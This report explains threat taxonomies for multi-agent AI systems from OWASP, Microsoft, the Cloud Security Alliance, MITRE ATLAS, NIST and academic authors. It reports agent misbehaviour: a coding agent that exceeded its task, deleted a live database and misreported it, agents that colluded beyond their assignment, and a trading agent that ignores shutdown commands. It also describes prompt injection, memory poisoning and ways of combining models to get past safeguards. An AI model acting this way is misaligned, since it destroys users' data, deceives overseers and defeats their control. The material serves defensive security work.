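These measures work against outsiders and impostors, but not against a harmful request that genuine agents pass on. OWASP's definition of ASI07 therefore also includes a lack of semantic validation. Semantic validation checks whether a message makes sense for the task, and it is much harder to build than a signature check.

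### Cascading Failures (ASI08)

A cascade can start with a malicious prompt, a poisoned memory or an honest mistake. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* explains that ASI08 differs from the other threats in how the fault spreads, regardless of its origin.

Sotiropoulos gives the example of a company whose agents defend its network. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. The other agents treat its alert as authoritative and follow automatic procedures that shut down services and disconnect parts of the network, causing an outage.

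PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* describes three other routes: a planner invents an unsafe step and another agent carries it out automatically, a poisoned memory keeps shaping new plans after its source is gone, or an orchestrator installs a faulty update on every agent connected to it.

Sotiropoulos recommends containing a cascade with rate limits, the division of agents into separate groups, and logs that record where each piece of information came from. OWASP also advises designers to assume that models, agents and outside services will fail at some point. Suppose an orchestrator needs to update the 200 agents it manages. If it updates five and waits an hour before continuing, a fault that appears within the hour affects five agents instead of 200. However, the wait also delays urgent security fixes, which reach the other 195 agents an hour later.

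### Rogue Agents (ASI10)

ASI10 covers what an agent does after it turns rogue, which a goal hijack or a malicious tool can cause. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* gives hidden goals, the takeover of trusted workflows, collusion and self-replication as examples. Microsoft also includes agents that drift into harmful behaviour without an attacker.

Sotiropoulos illustrates the entry with a coding agent made by Replit. The agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a live database, then gave misleading answers instead of reporting what it had done. It exceeded its task, but the case involved no collusion or self-replication. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seven months after the Top 10 appeared better illustrate the multi-agent side of the entry, because they recruited one another and divided up work that OpenAI had never assigned.

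Snyk's *Rogue agents* notes that rules that check one action at a time can miss a harmful pattern. Sotiropoulos therefore advises owners to watch for changes in behaviour, unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and to take anomalies as seriously as signs of a dishonest employee. The advice about communication partners fits the OpenAI case well because the company had meant its agents to work alone.

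Stopping a rogue agent can also be difficult. OWASP describes a hypothetical trading agent that misreads an instruction, makes risky trades and ignores software commands to shut down. Staff have to disconnect it from the network by hand while the losses grow. An emergency switch in the underlying infrastructure would avoid this because it works even when the agent ignores commands.

### The principle of least agency

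Least agency limits what an agent may decide for itself, unlike least privilege, which limits what it can reach. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on software identities, traces the term "least agency" to the Top 10 and defines it as the minimum autonomy an agent needs for its task. The security company ThreatLocker describes OWASP's version as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, especially where it adds no value.

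Suppose the shop's coding agent is allowed to install packages on a test machine. Under least privilege, the owner gives it no access to the live website or the customer records. Under least agency, the owner also decides whether it may choose the package itself, try another method after a failure, start further agents or save notes for later sessions. The owner might allow none of these and tell the agent to install one named version and then stop.

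In some cases the owner can do without an agent. If the research agent's only job is to find the library's latest version number, an ordinary program can fetch it from the library's official site. Then no model reads the attacker's page or follows the instruction planted there.

Least agency, like a fixed plan, makes a system less able to adapt. It is also hard to audit, because software can compare two lists of permissions but there is no accepted measure of autonomy. NHIMG notes that no single standard governs the term, and that some teams apply it only to the actions an agent may execute, while others include planning, memory and delegation.

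### How the guide finds threats in a trading system

OWASP's threat modelling guide works through three examples, which *Case Studies* summarises: an agent that handles staff expense claims, a group of agents built with ElizaOS, and MCP. All three are plausible scenarios, not real incidents. Although the guide's title refers to multi-agent systems, the expense system has only one agent.

ElizaOS is open-source software for building agents that can hold and trade cryptocurrency. The analysis first describes the system, which has several agents, plugins from outside developers, digital wallets and connections to more than one blockchain. It then divides the system into layers, using the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO model, and identifies threats within and across them. The table lists four of these threats and adds whether each could also affect a single agent.

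| Part of the system | Threat | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins | A malicious plugin steals an agent's credentials (T29) | Yes |
| Wallets | A thief obtains the private keys and takes the money (T34) | Yes |
| An agent's working loop | The agent keeps submitting costly transactions (T32) | Yes |
| The market | Agents reacting to the same signals set off a crash (T38) | No |

The most serious findings come from linking the layers. For example, a plugin can read a wallet's keys, and an attacker can empty the wallet. An analyst could miss this by examining only the wallets, where the keys might seem out of outsiders' reach, or only the plugins, where the problem might look like a minor fault in optional software.

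Of the four threats, only T38 requires several agents. OWASP calls it "emergent collusion", although the agents in the scenario never agree on anything. Each agent sensibly sells when prices fall, which lowers prices further, much as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010.

The guide recommends hard spending limits and circuit breakers because nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction. For example, a runaway agent that submits a transaction every ten seconds, with a $2 fee each time, would spend $720 on fees in an hour. A limit of $50 an hour would stop it after 25 transactions, or about four minutes. To prevent T38, the limits would also have to apply to the agents as a group, since many agents can together cause a crash while each stays within its own limit.

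### One attack under four entries

The package planted in the online shop's upgrade plan falls under at least four entries of the Top 10:

| Step of the attack | Entry | A defence at this step |
|---|---|---|
| A web page changes what the agents set out to do | ASI01 | Screen outside text and fix the goal in advance |
| The false requirement stays in the shared notes | ASI06 | Check information before storing it |
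| The system accepts the attacker's package | ASI04 | Install only approved versions |
| The attacker's program runs on the test machine | ASI05 | Run new code in a sandbox |

ASI03 arguably applies too, because the coding agent used its authority for an outsider. ASI07 applies if it covers any unsafe handoff in which one agent causes another to act, as the security company Zealynx reads it. A narrower reading might exclude this case, because nobody forged or altered a message. Zealynx advises security teams to file many unsafe handoffs under both ASI07 and the entry for the eventual harm.

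Some boundaries between categories are clearer. Indusface, another security company, classifies harmful use of a permitted tool as ASI02, unless the agent inherited someone else's credentials (ASI03) or the misuse led to unintended code execution (ASI05).

OWASP says in a related list of agent risks that some overlap of this kind is intentional, because the common risks reinforce one another and share causes. It designed the Top 10 for practitioners, who need to know where to add protection. The overlap helps them because each of the four headings marks a different place to stop the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* adds that a list organised by agent behaviour should stay relevant as products change.

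The same overlap makes the Top 10 a poor tool for counting attacks. One analyst might record the attack on the shop as a single goal hijack and another as four separate findings, so their totals would differ for the same incidents. A company that reports fewer ASI05 findings this year may have improved its sandboxes, or its analysts may have started filing the same attacks under ASI04.

### Revisions and the scoring system

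OWASP revised *Threats and Mitigations* to version 1.1 in December 2025 to match the Top 10. A year later, the Top 10 was still in its first edition and the multi-agent guide still at version 1.0, although *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) had proposed additional threats in August 2025. In November 2026, OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*. The first version gave technical advice on designing and deploying agents, so the document complements the threat lists.

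OWASP has also developed a scoring system, AIVSS, to help owners decide which problems to fix first. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from a flaw's rating on CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale security teams already use for software. It then takes account of ten features of an agent that can amplify the harm, and of the defences already in place. The reasoning is that the same flaw matters more in an agent that acts alone and can run commands than in a chatbot that only produces text.

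Such scores can look more precise than they are. OWASP includes a caveat about ordinal scales, which rank items without guaranteeing equal gaps between them. A risk that scores 8 is more serious than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as serious.

AIVSS has its own list of ten risks, which experts ranked by severity. Tool misuse ranks first, cascading failures third, and the exploitation of orchestration and multi-agent systems fourth. Goal manipulation ranks last, although the matching entry, ASI01, is listed first in the Top 10. Unlike the Top 10, the AIVSS list has a separate entry for untraceability, the inability to establish which agent did what. An appendix matches the two lists for teams that use both.

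## How do Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance, MITRE and NIST classify the threats?

OWASP lists the risks that developers should guard against, and four other organisations sort the same attacks differently. Microsoft lists the ways an agent system can fail, the Cloud Security Alliance sorts threats by the part of the system they affect, and MITRE records what attackers do and why. NIST classifies attacks on machine learning and is adapting a government catalogue of security controls to AI agents.

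### Microsoft's failure modes

A failure mode is a way in which a system can go wrong, with or without an attacker. Microsoft published a list of failure modes for older AI systems in 2019, according to its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). In April 2025, its AI Red Team published one for agents, based on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across the company and the team's own early tests. This list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, covers systems ranging from a single agent that follows set steps at a user's request to groups of agents that react to events and largely choose their own steps.

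Version 1 separates novel failures, which are unique to agents, from older failures that agents make worse. In the online shop, four of the novel failures might look like this:

- **Agent compromise:** an attacker changes the research agent's standing instructions.
- **Agent injection:** an attacker adds a malicious fourth agent, and the planner starts giving it work.
- **Agent impersonation:** a malicious agent poses as the coding agent and receives its assignments.
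- **Agent flow manipulation:** an attacker changes the order of work so that the planner skips a security review.

Microsoft also counts multi-agent jailbreaks as novel. In these attacks, an attacker gets one agent to produce text that breaks the next agent's safeguards.

The older failures include memory poisoning, bypassing human approval and cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. A chatbot can also read a hostile web page, but an agent can act on its contents and store them for later sessions.

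"Novel" in Microsoft's taxonomy means new compared with earlier AI systems. Yang and colleagues instead ask whether an effect depends on several agents interacting. An attacker who rewrites a lone agent's instructions causes a novel failure in Microsoft's sense, but the effect doesn't depend on interaction between agents. Counting Microsoft's novel failures would therefore overstate how many are specific to multi-agent systems.

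### What prompted version 2?

Microsoft published version 2 in June 2026 and gave four reasons for the revision. One was the rapid spread of OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026 and soon had more than 336,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. An early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. In the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and passwords. Its skills marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including password stealers disguised as trading bots.

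MCP had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools. Computer-use agents, which operate software by looking at the screen and clicking, had moved from research into products. The red team had also spent a year attacking agent systems in use, so it could check its predictions against results.

Version 2 adds seven failure modes:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** an outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in ordinary-language instructions that change an agent's behaviour. The component's program code can be clean.
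- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's final goal, although the attacker never fully takes over the agent.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to an orchestrator that does not check them.
- **Computer-use agent visual attack:** an agent obeys instructions on a screen that look harmless to people or escape their notice, such as text too small to read, controls outside the visible area or commands inside an image.
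- **Session context contamination:** an attacker plants information early in a long session, and it biases the agent's later reasoning without setting off a safeguard at any step.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for example by poisoning a tool's description or making one server override another.
- **Capability and architecture disclosure:** an agent reveals how it works, including its tools, the structure of its instructions and the rules for when it asks a person for approval.

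Inter-agent trust escalation is the only addition that requires more than one agent. The others can affect a single agent, though interaction between agents may spread the harm. For instance, session context contamination could begin with a false claim in the research agent's notes that the library's old security checks no longer matter. Several hours later, the planner might leave those checks out of its steps.

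Some of the categories overlap. A poisoned tool description fits both supply chain compromise, which describes how the component reached the system, and MCP abuse, which describes what it exploits. Two analysts could therefore count the same attack under different categories, as with OWASP's Top 10.

### What a year of attacks confirmed

The red team found that human approval was a weak safeguard and that hostile outside content was the most reliable way into a system. Microsoft reports that the testers often combined such content with memory poisoning. One successful injection was enough, because the agent then carried the instruction into later sessions. This fits the results of Cohen and colleagues, whose email worm also relied on stored text.

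Many of the most damaging attacks began with an agent describing its tools or rules, often because the testers simply asked. These details can show an attacker which tool to target and when the system will ask for approval, whereas an ordinary chatbot that reveals its instructions mainly embarrasses its maker. MASLeak obtained similar information from the system's final answers alone.

Contaminating a session was effective and hard to detect. The planted information and each later step looked normal, so a defender had to analyse the whole session to see the pattern, which most of the systems tested could not do. Microsoft recommends recording where each part of an agent's context came from, separating trusted instructions from retrieved text, and limiting how much outside content can accumulate in a session. But a strict limit would make a research agent less useful, since its job is to read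 outside content.

These findings give version 2 a firmer basis than version 1, which was largely a set of predictions. They are still hard to compare with other evidence, because Microsoft does not say how many systems it tested or how many attempts it made. Microsoft also reports that the tests disproved some of the original predictions, but its announcement does not identify them. Listing them would help defenders decide which threats need less attention.

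Microsoft intends the taxonomy for people who design, defend and attack agent systems. It advises them to ask whether each failure mode could happen in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. It warns against treating the taxonomy as a compliance checklist. It expects to extend the taxonomy as agents gain larger memories, start other agents on their own and act in the physical world.

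### MAESTRO's seven layers

The shop's owner could use MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) to work out where to look for goal hijacking. Ken Huang introduced the method in February 2025. He co-chairs AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents the method for security engineers, AI researchers and developers.

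An analyst divides a system into seven layers, lists the threats to each, and then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. The analyst then ranks the threats by likelihood and harm and chooses defences. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, argues that older methods remain useful but miss problems specific to agents. Its examples include collusion and Sybil identities, which are fake identities that one attacker creates to pose as many participants.

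The table follows the planted package through the seven layers of the online shop.

| Layer | What it contains | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | The language models behind the agents | The research agent's model accepts the attacker's line as a genuine requirement |
| Data operations | Stored and retrieved information | The line enters the shared notes |
| Agent frameworks | Software that runs agents and their tasks | The planner turns the line into a step and assigns it to the coding agent |
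| Deployment and infrastructure | Machines and networks | The coding agent installs the package, and the attacker's program runs |
| Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and alerts | The logs show three ordinary handoffs, so nobody receives an alert |
| Security and compliance | Rules and permissions that apply across the other layers | No rule limits the coding agent to approved packages |
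| Agent ecosystem | Users, services and agents that deal with one another | The attacker uses stolen passwords to send other companies' agents requests in the shop's name |

A defence in any of several layers could have stopped the attack. MAESTRO helps people divide the work of defending these layers, since the person who manages the shop's machines probably doesn't choose its language models.

As with OWASP's trading agents, the most useful findings come from tracing how the layers connect, here from an editable web page to a running program.

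The layers are less helpful for classifying problems between agents. An analyst could file a handoff from the planner to the coding agent under agent frameworks, which carry it, or under the agent ecosystem, where agents interact. Either choice is defensible, but an analyst reviewing one layer may miss the handoff by assuming that the other covers it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* applies MAESTRO to A2A, in which each task has an identifier. For the shop, the analyst would need to ask questions in three different MAESTRO layers: who else could learn the identifier, whether the receiving agent checks the sender, and whether the logs would reveal an impostor.

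MAESTRO is based on expert analysis of how people build agents and contains no measurements of how often attacks occur. *Overview*, the introduction to a community playbook for the method, presents it as a complement to OWASP's threat catalogue. The catalogue lists possible threats, and MAESTRO's layers help an analyst find where they apply. The result depends on how well the analyst knows the system, because the analysis will miss threats that involve a connection left off the diagram.

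### From seven layers to ten

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three operational domains. Cross-cutting layers cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity. The Alliance compares a compromised agent to a dishonest employee who has valid logins and works at machine speed. It released this version for open peer review on 22 June 2026, so the framework is likely to change.

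The extra detail has a cost. If an analyst checks every pair of layers for a threat that crosses between them, the number of pairs for *n* layers is:

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Seven layers give 21 pairs, and ten give 45. A small team might reasonably start with the pairs that connect untrusted data to an agent that can act.

Teams also have to keep track of which version they use. OWASP's multi-agent guide, including its example of agents trading cryptocurrency, uses the seven-layer version. A team that moves to ten layers must match the two sets of layers before it can compare new results with older ones layer by layer.

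### How MITRE ATLAS describes attackers

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) starts with the attacker rather than the system. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS grew out of a list of attacks on machine learning that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020.

MITRE modelled ATLAS on its older catalogue, ATT&CK. ATLAS launched in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also has mitigations, which are defences against techniques, and case studies, which show how attackers or researchers combined techniques in a particular attack.

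An online guide titled *MITRE ATLAS* shows how these parts are linked. An attacker who wants to learn about a system (the Discovery tactic) may try to work out which family of models it uses (a technique). One mitigation is to use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. A technique can have several mitigations, and one mitigation can work against several techniques.

In September 2025, MITRE began to record how strong the evidence for each technique was. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

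- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** testers have shown that it works in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The levels are useful because an ATLAS entry alone does not show that criminals use a technique. But a single real incident is enough for a technique to be labeled "realized", so the label does not mean that the technique is common. A technique labeled "feasible" may also be easy for criminals to copy.

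The next table shows how ATLAS grew. The figures for November 2025 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies by April 2026. The contributors included Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. Much of the growth reflects this extra effort, so it does not measure how quickly attacks are increasing.

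### Techniques aimed at agents

In autumn 2025, MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. MITRE added more in 2026. The table lists some of them.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Added |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants instructions in an agent's memory or current conversation | 2025 |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes a settings file, which affects every agent that shares it | 2025 |
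| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Finds out which tools and data an agent can use and what activates it | 2025 |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Gets an agent to send data out through a normal tool, such as email | 2025 |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Leaves harmful content where an agent will retrieve it | 2026 |
| AI Agent Clickbait | Designs a page that lures a browsing agent into clicking or running something | 2026 |
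| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Alters a tool that the agent already uses | 2026 |
| AI Agent, for command and control | Uses the victim's own agent to receive and carry out orders | 2026 |

Command and control is the channel through which an intruder directs a compromised system. According to MITRE's *AI Agent*, an agent suits this purpose because it can often run commands, reach the internet and use other services on the victim's network. An intruder who controls the agent may therefore not need to install a separate program.

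A related ATLAS entry came from SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through an OpenAI service for building assistants. According to Zenity, this hid malicious traffic among normal requests to an AI provider. The case has little in common with prompt injection, which ATLAS also covers, because the intruder used the AI service to relay commands and did not need to deceive an agent.

Investigators can use ATLAS numbers as common labels for what they find. Microsoft (2026) used them to classify an online marketing trend in which companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicked, the instructions told their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft labelled this prompt injection and context poisoning, so a security team that already watches for those techniques can recognize the trend as relevant, even if it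 has never thought of advertisers as attackers.

None of the eight techniques in the table requires a second agent, although several could affect one. For example, modifying a shared configuration can change many agents at once, and MITRE notes under *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* that a poisoned tool may also manipulate later processes. The ATLAS technique most similar to Lee and Tiwari's worms is an older one, LLM Prompt Self-Replication.

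### Four investigations of OpenClaw

When OpenClaw spread in early 2026, MITRE tried a faster way to study new attacks. MITRE (2026) published four case studies on 9 February, about two weeks after the earliest of the events:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Some revealed passwords for connected services, and the researcher could take control of an agent through its chat window.
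- Researchers published a skill with a hidden malicious prompt. They exploited a flaw in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's machine within milliseconds.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in an agent, which then took new orders from a remote server.

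The cases come from security researchers, so they show what an attacker could do, not how often criminals did it. In each one, the attack on an agent came from a person or a web page, not from another agent. The cases also show that agent security depends closely on ordinary security, since a password on the control panel would have prevented the first attack.

MITRE found seven new techniques in the investigation and matched most of the methods to defences. For three of them, including changes to an agent's configuration, it listed the defence as still under investigation. This gap matters because Zhang and colleagues tested an OpenClaw worm that spread through a configuration change.

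### Where ATLAS ends and ATT&CK begins

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, while ATT&CK covers attacks on computers and networks generally. An attacker may use AI without attacking an AI system. GTG-1002, for example, broke into ordinary systems, so its campaign fits ATT&CK. Most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also fits ATT&CK, except for the steps that exploited AI software.

The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK has become less clear. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced on 13 October, adds techniques that target or use AI, as well as an AI-assisted break-in at the Mexican government. The catalogue's section on company networks now contains 227 techniques. A security team facing both kinds of attack needs both ATLAS and ATT&CK. Their shared tactics make it easier to place a prompt injection and the password theft that followed it on one timeline.

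ATLAS suits people who monitor systems, investigate incidents or imitate attackers in tests, but it suits some developers less well. The guide *MITRE ATLAS* criticises the framework's heavy emphasis on older attacks against machine learning, such as poisoning training data. A company that rents a model from a large provider can do little about many of these attacks and may find the full matrix overwhelming. The maturity filter helps such a company find the techniques with better evidence, but the company still has to decide which ones apply.

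MITRE is also working on ready-made attack simulations. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. This test can show whether one model follows hostile instructions, but not whether a planner would pass them to a coding agent that follows them.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

NIST has a finished taxonomy, AI 100-2, and several newer agent projects at earlier stages. It published the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. The taxonomy covers machine learning as a whole and draws on published research. Its intended readers include developers, researchers and standards writers, who need agreed definitions more than a short list of priorities.

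NIST first separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It then classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and can control. For predictive systems, the main classes are evasion, which changes an input so that the model misjudges it; poisoning, which corrupts the training data or model; and attacks on privacy.

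For generative systems, NIST distinguishes among supply-chain attacks, direct attacks through a user's prompt, and indirect prompt injection. The planted line on the library's web page is an indirect prompt injection.

This classification describes how the attack enters the system more precisely than what happens afterward. It makes clear that the attacker needs no access to the model, but it has no separate class for the planner's decision to pass the request to an agent with greater permissions. NIST briefly discusses agents, noting that they inherit the weaknesses of their models, that tools increase the possible harm, and that research on agent security is at an early stage.

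### Which of NIST's agent projects are finished?

NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI. A security control is a specific safeguard, such as recording who used an account. NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, covers every kind of information system, so organisations have to adapt it. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance adapted in this way.

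The proposed overlays include one for a single agent and another for multi-agent systems. The separation is practical because each overlay can apply the general catalogue's existing control for least privilege differently. In the shop, the single-agent overlay might require the owner to limit the coding agent's access to the website's code. The multi-agent overlay might add that the planner cannot pass on more authority than it has, and that the logs must record who originally requested each action.

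These examples are only possibilities, because NIST has not finalised the agent overlays and lists both as proposed use cases. Its annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay shows the intended format but does not establish what the agent overlays will require. An organisation that claims to follow NIST's multi-agent controls is therefore following a proposal or its own reading of the general catalogue.

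NIST plans to focus the overlays on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. This focus suits stolen records, altered plans and crashed services, but it suits some group failures less well. For example, several selling agents that collude to raise prices may harm customers without leaking secrets, altering records or interrupting any service.

A broader AI Agent Standards Initiative covers how agents connect, prove their identity and stay under control. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST invited public participation with deadlines in March and April 2026. The consultation collects opinions and evidence but creates no requirements.

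One response, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), told NIST that agents with delegated authority, shared memory and a means of communication have qualitatively distinct vulnerabilities. The earlier proposal for separate overlays is consistent with that claim. However, a separate overlay would be useful even if most multi-agent failures were worse versions of single-agent ones, because the owner would still have to secure the handoffs between agents.

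### The four schemes compared

The shop's owner can use the schemes together because they serve different purposes. Microsoft's taxonomy names possible failures, MAESTRO helps locate them, ATLAS describes how an attacker might cause them, and NIST's overlays may eventually specify which controls to adopt. The table describes the schemes as of December 2026.

| | Microsoft | MAESTRO | MITRE ATLAS | NIST |
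|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it sorts** | Ways an agent system can fail | Threats by layer of the system | Attackers' aims and methods | Attacks on machine learning, and controls for AI systems |
| **Who made it** | Microsoft's AI Red Team | Ken Huang and the Cloud Security Alliance | MITRE, with companies and researchers | A US government agency |
| **Evidence** | Interviews and early tests, then a year of red-team attacks | Expert analysis of system designs | Research, demonstrations and real incidents | Published research for the taxonomy |
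| **Main users** | Designers, defenders and red teams | Security engineers and developers | Security monitors, investigators and testers | Researchers, developers and organisations choosing controls |
| **Interaction between agents** | Names several failures, including false claims of identity and rank | Looks for collusion, fake identities and threats that cross layers | Covers self-replicating prompts and shared configurations, but most agent techniques need only one agent | Has no separate class in the taxonomy, but proposes a multi-agent overlay |
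| **Status** | Version 2 published in June 2026 | Seven-layer version published; ten-layer version released for peer review | Published, with monthly updates | AI 100-2 final; both agent overlays proposed |

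## How well do the published taxonomies cover multi-agent threats?

The practitioner taxonomies cover most of the individual steps in a multi-agent attack. They are weaker on how one step leads to the next, on agents that coordinate without an outside attacker, and on attack speed. Academic taxonomies address some of these topics directly, which makes the gaps easier to find.

### Tracing an attack from entry to harm

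Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a path. It starts from the attacker's position, passes through one or more points where agents interact, and ends in a failure of the whole system. They distinguish four starting positions:

- A1, external: the attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page.
- A2, user: the attacker sends requests through the normal user interface.
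- A3, member: the attacker controls one or more of the agents.
- A4, infrastructure: the attacker controls a shared component, such as the coordinator or the memory store.

From there, the attack crosses some of six interfaces.

| Interface | What happens there | Example in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| I1 Admission | A user, agent, file or message enters the system | The research agent opens a web page |
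| I2 Message transfer | One agent sends information to another | The research agent reports to the planner |
| I3 State propagation | Stored information affects a later step | The planner rereads last week's notes |
| I4 Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates or uses a permission | The coding agent runs a program |
| I5 Collective commitment | Separate outputs become a group decision | Three reviewers approve a package |
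| I6 Detection and intervention | A person or program checks, blocks or repairs something | The owner disconnects the test machine |

The path ends in at least one of seven risks.

| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R1 Containment failure | The attacker's influence spreads beyond the agent or context it entered |
| R2 Loss of independence | Agents that should judge separately depend on one another or on a common source |
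| R3 Collective-decision failure | The attacker changes a vote or another group decision |
| R4 Goal failure | Interaction pushes a protected goal or course of action past its authorised limits |
| R5 Confidentiality breach | Protected information reaches an agent or outsider with no right to it |
| R6 Transitive authorisation failure | Instructions or permissions have effects outside their original purpose or scope |
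| R7 Availability failure | One attack degrades the service that other agents depend on |

One risk can lead to another. A false claim might spread between agents (R1), change their goals (R4), win a vote (R3), gain a permission (R6) and finally expose private data (R5). Yang and colleagues assembled this chain from separate papers, and no single study has demonstrated all of it.

Writing out the path shows where a defence leaves another route open. If the shop's owner filters messages between agents (I2) to protect customer records, an agent may still read the same records in the shared notes (I3). The path also depends on how the owner set up the system, so the scheme has eight more headings for conditions such as which agents can message each other and who holds the permissions.

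### Threats without an outside attacker

Every path in this scheme begins with an adversary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues revised in April 2026, also covers harm that arises without one. It has ten classes of threat:

- failures of privacy
- collusion
- exploitation of other agents' resources
- swarm attacks
- heterogeneous attacks
- attacks on overseers
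- cascades
- conflicts of interest
- physical attacks
- manipulation of people and institutions

A heterogeneous attack combines agents with different abilities and safeguards. In a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, the attacker gave the difficult programming to Claude 3 Opus and the parts Opus would refuse to a weaker model with its safeguards removed. Together the models produced vulnerable code in 43 percent of attempts. Each model alone succeeded in less than 3 percent, so testing them separately would have missed most of the danger.

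Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also propose recording where the harmful intent came from. A person may have specified it, the agents may have developed it through training, or a person may have set a broad goal that the agents pursued in a harmful way. The damage can look identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Access controls help against a malicious user, while a fault in training requires changing the rewards.

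The ten classes deliberately include threats that nobody has yet observed in use, so being listed does not mean a threat is common. The list is also not fully independent of OWASP's work, because Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario contributed to both.

### Sorting threats by layer and delay

Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model, from April 2026, divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance. MAESTRO also has seven layers, but they are different. For example, Chu's model has a layer for an agent's reasoning and no separate layer for machines and networks.

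Chu also sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm:

- T1: the harm occurs within the same run of the model.
- T2: it occurs later in the same session.
- T3: it occurs in a later session.
- T4: no session sets the limit, because the cause is a hidden trigger in the model or a gradual drift in behaviour.

In Chu's example of a T3 attack, a customer sends a support agent a receipt containing tiny text. The customer uses this text to instruct the agent to remember that it should approve their refunds above $500 without checks. Six weeks later, the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Each session's records look routine on their own, so an investigator has to compare the two sessions.

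Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven layers and four delays, which has 28 cells. Some papers went into several cells, for a total of 144 entries. The six cells for slow attacks (T3 and T4) on coordination, the ecosystem and governance contain only nine entries, or 6.3 percent of the total, while an even spread would put about 31 there. Chu considers these threats the most severe, but the grid classifies threats only by subject and timing, not by how much harm they do.

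Chu sorted the papers alone. The 6.3 percent figure stayed between 4.8 and 8.3 percent when some entries were randomly changed or removed, but such tests cannot reveal a consistent bias in one person's judgement. Some smaller claims are less secure. Chu found no published defence for seven cells and says that three of them contain documented attacks. That count should be at least five, because Chu's own worked example places *Sleeper Agents*, a study of hidden triggers in language models, in two of the other four cells.

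### Can a control at one layer detect an attack at another?

Chu offers a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. Let *d* be a detector that reads only data from one layer, and let *a* be an attack that changes only data in a different layer. Then:

Pr(*d* raises an alarm | *a*) = Pr(*d* raises an alarm | no attack)

The attack doesn't change the data that the detector reads, so it cannot change how often the detector raises an alarm. Suppose the shop has a filter that flags 2 percent of harmless web pages. If an impostor agent sends the planner a false message over the internal channel, the web pages stay the same and the filter still flags 2 percent of them. The owner therefore needs a separate check on messages.

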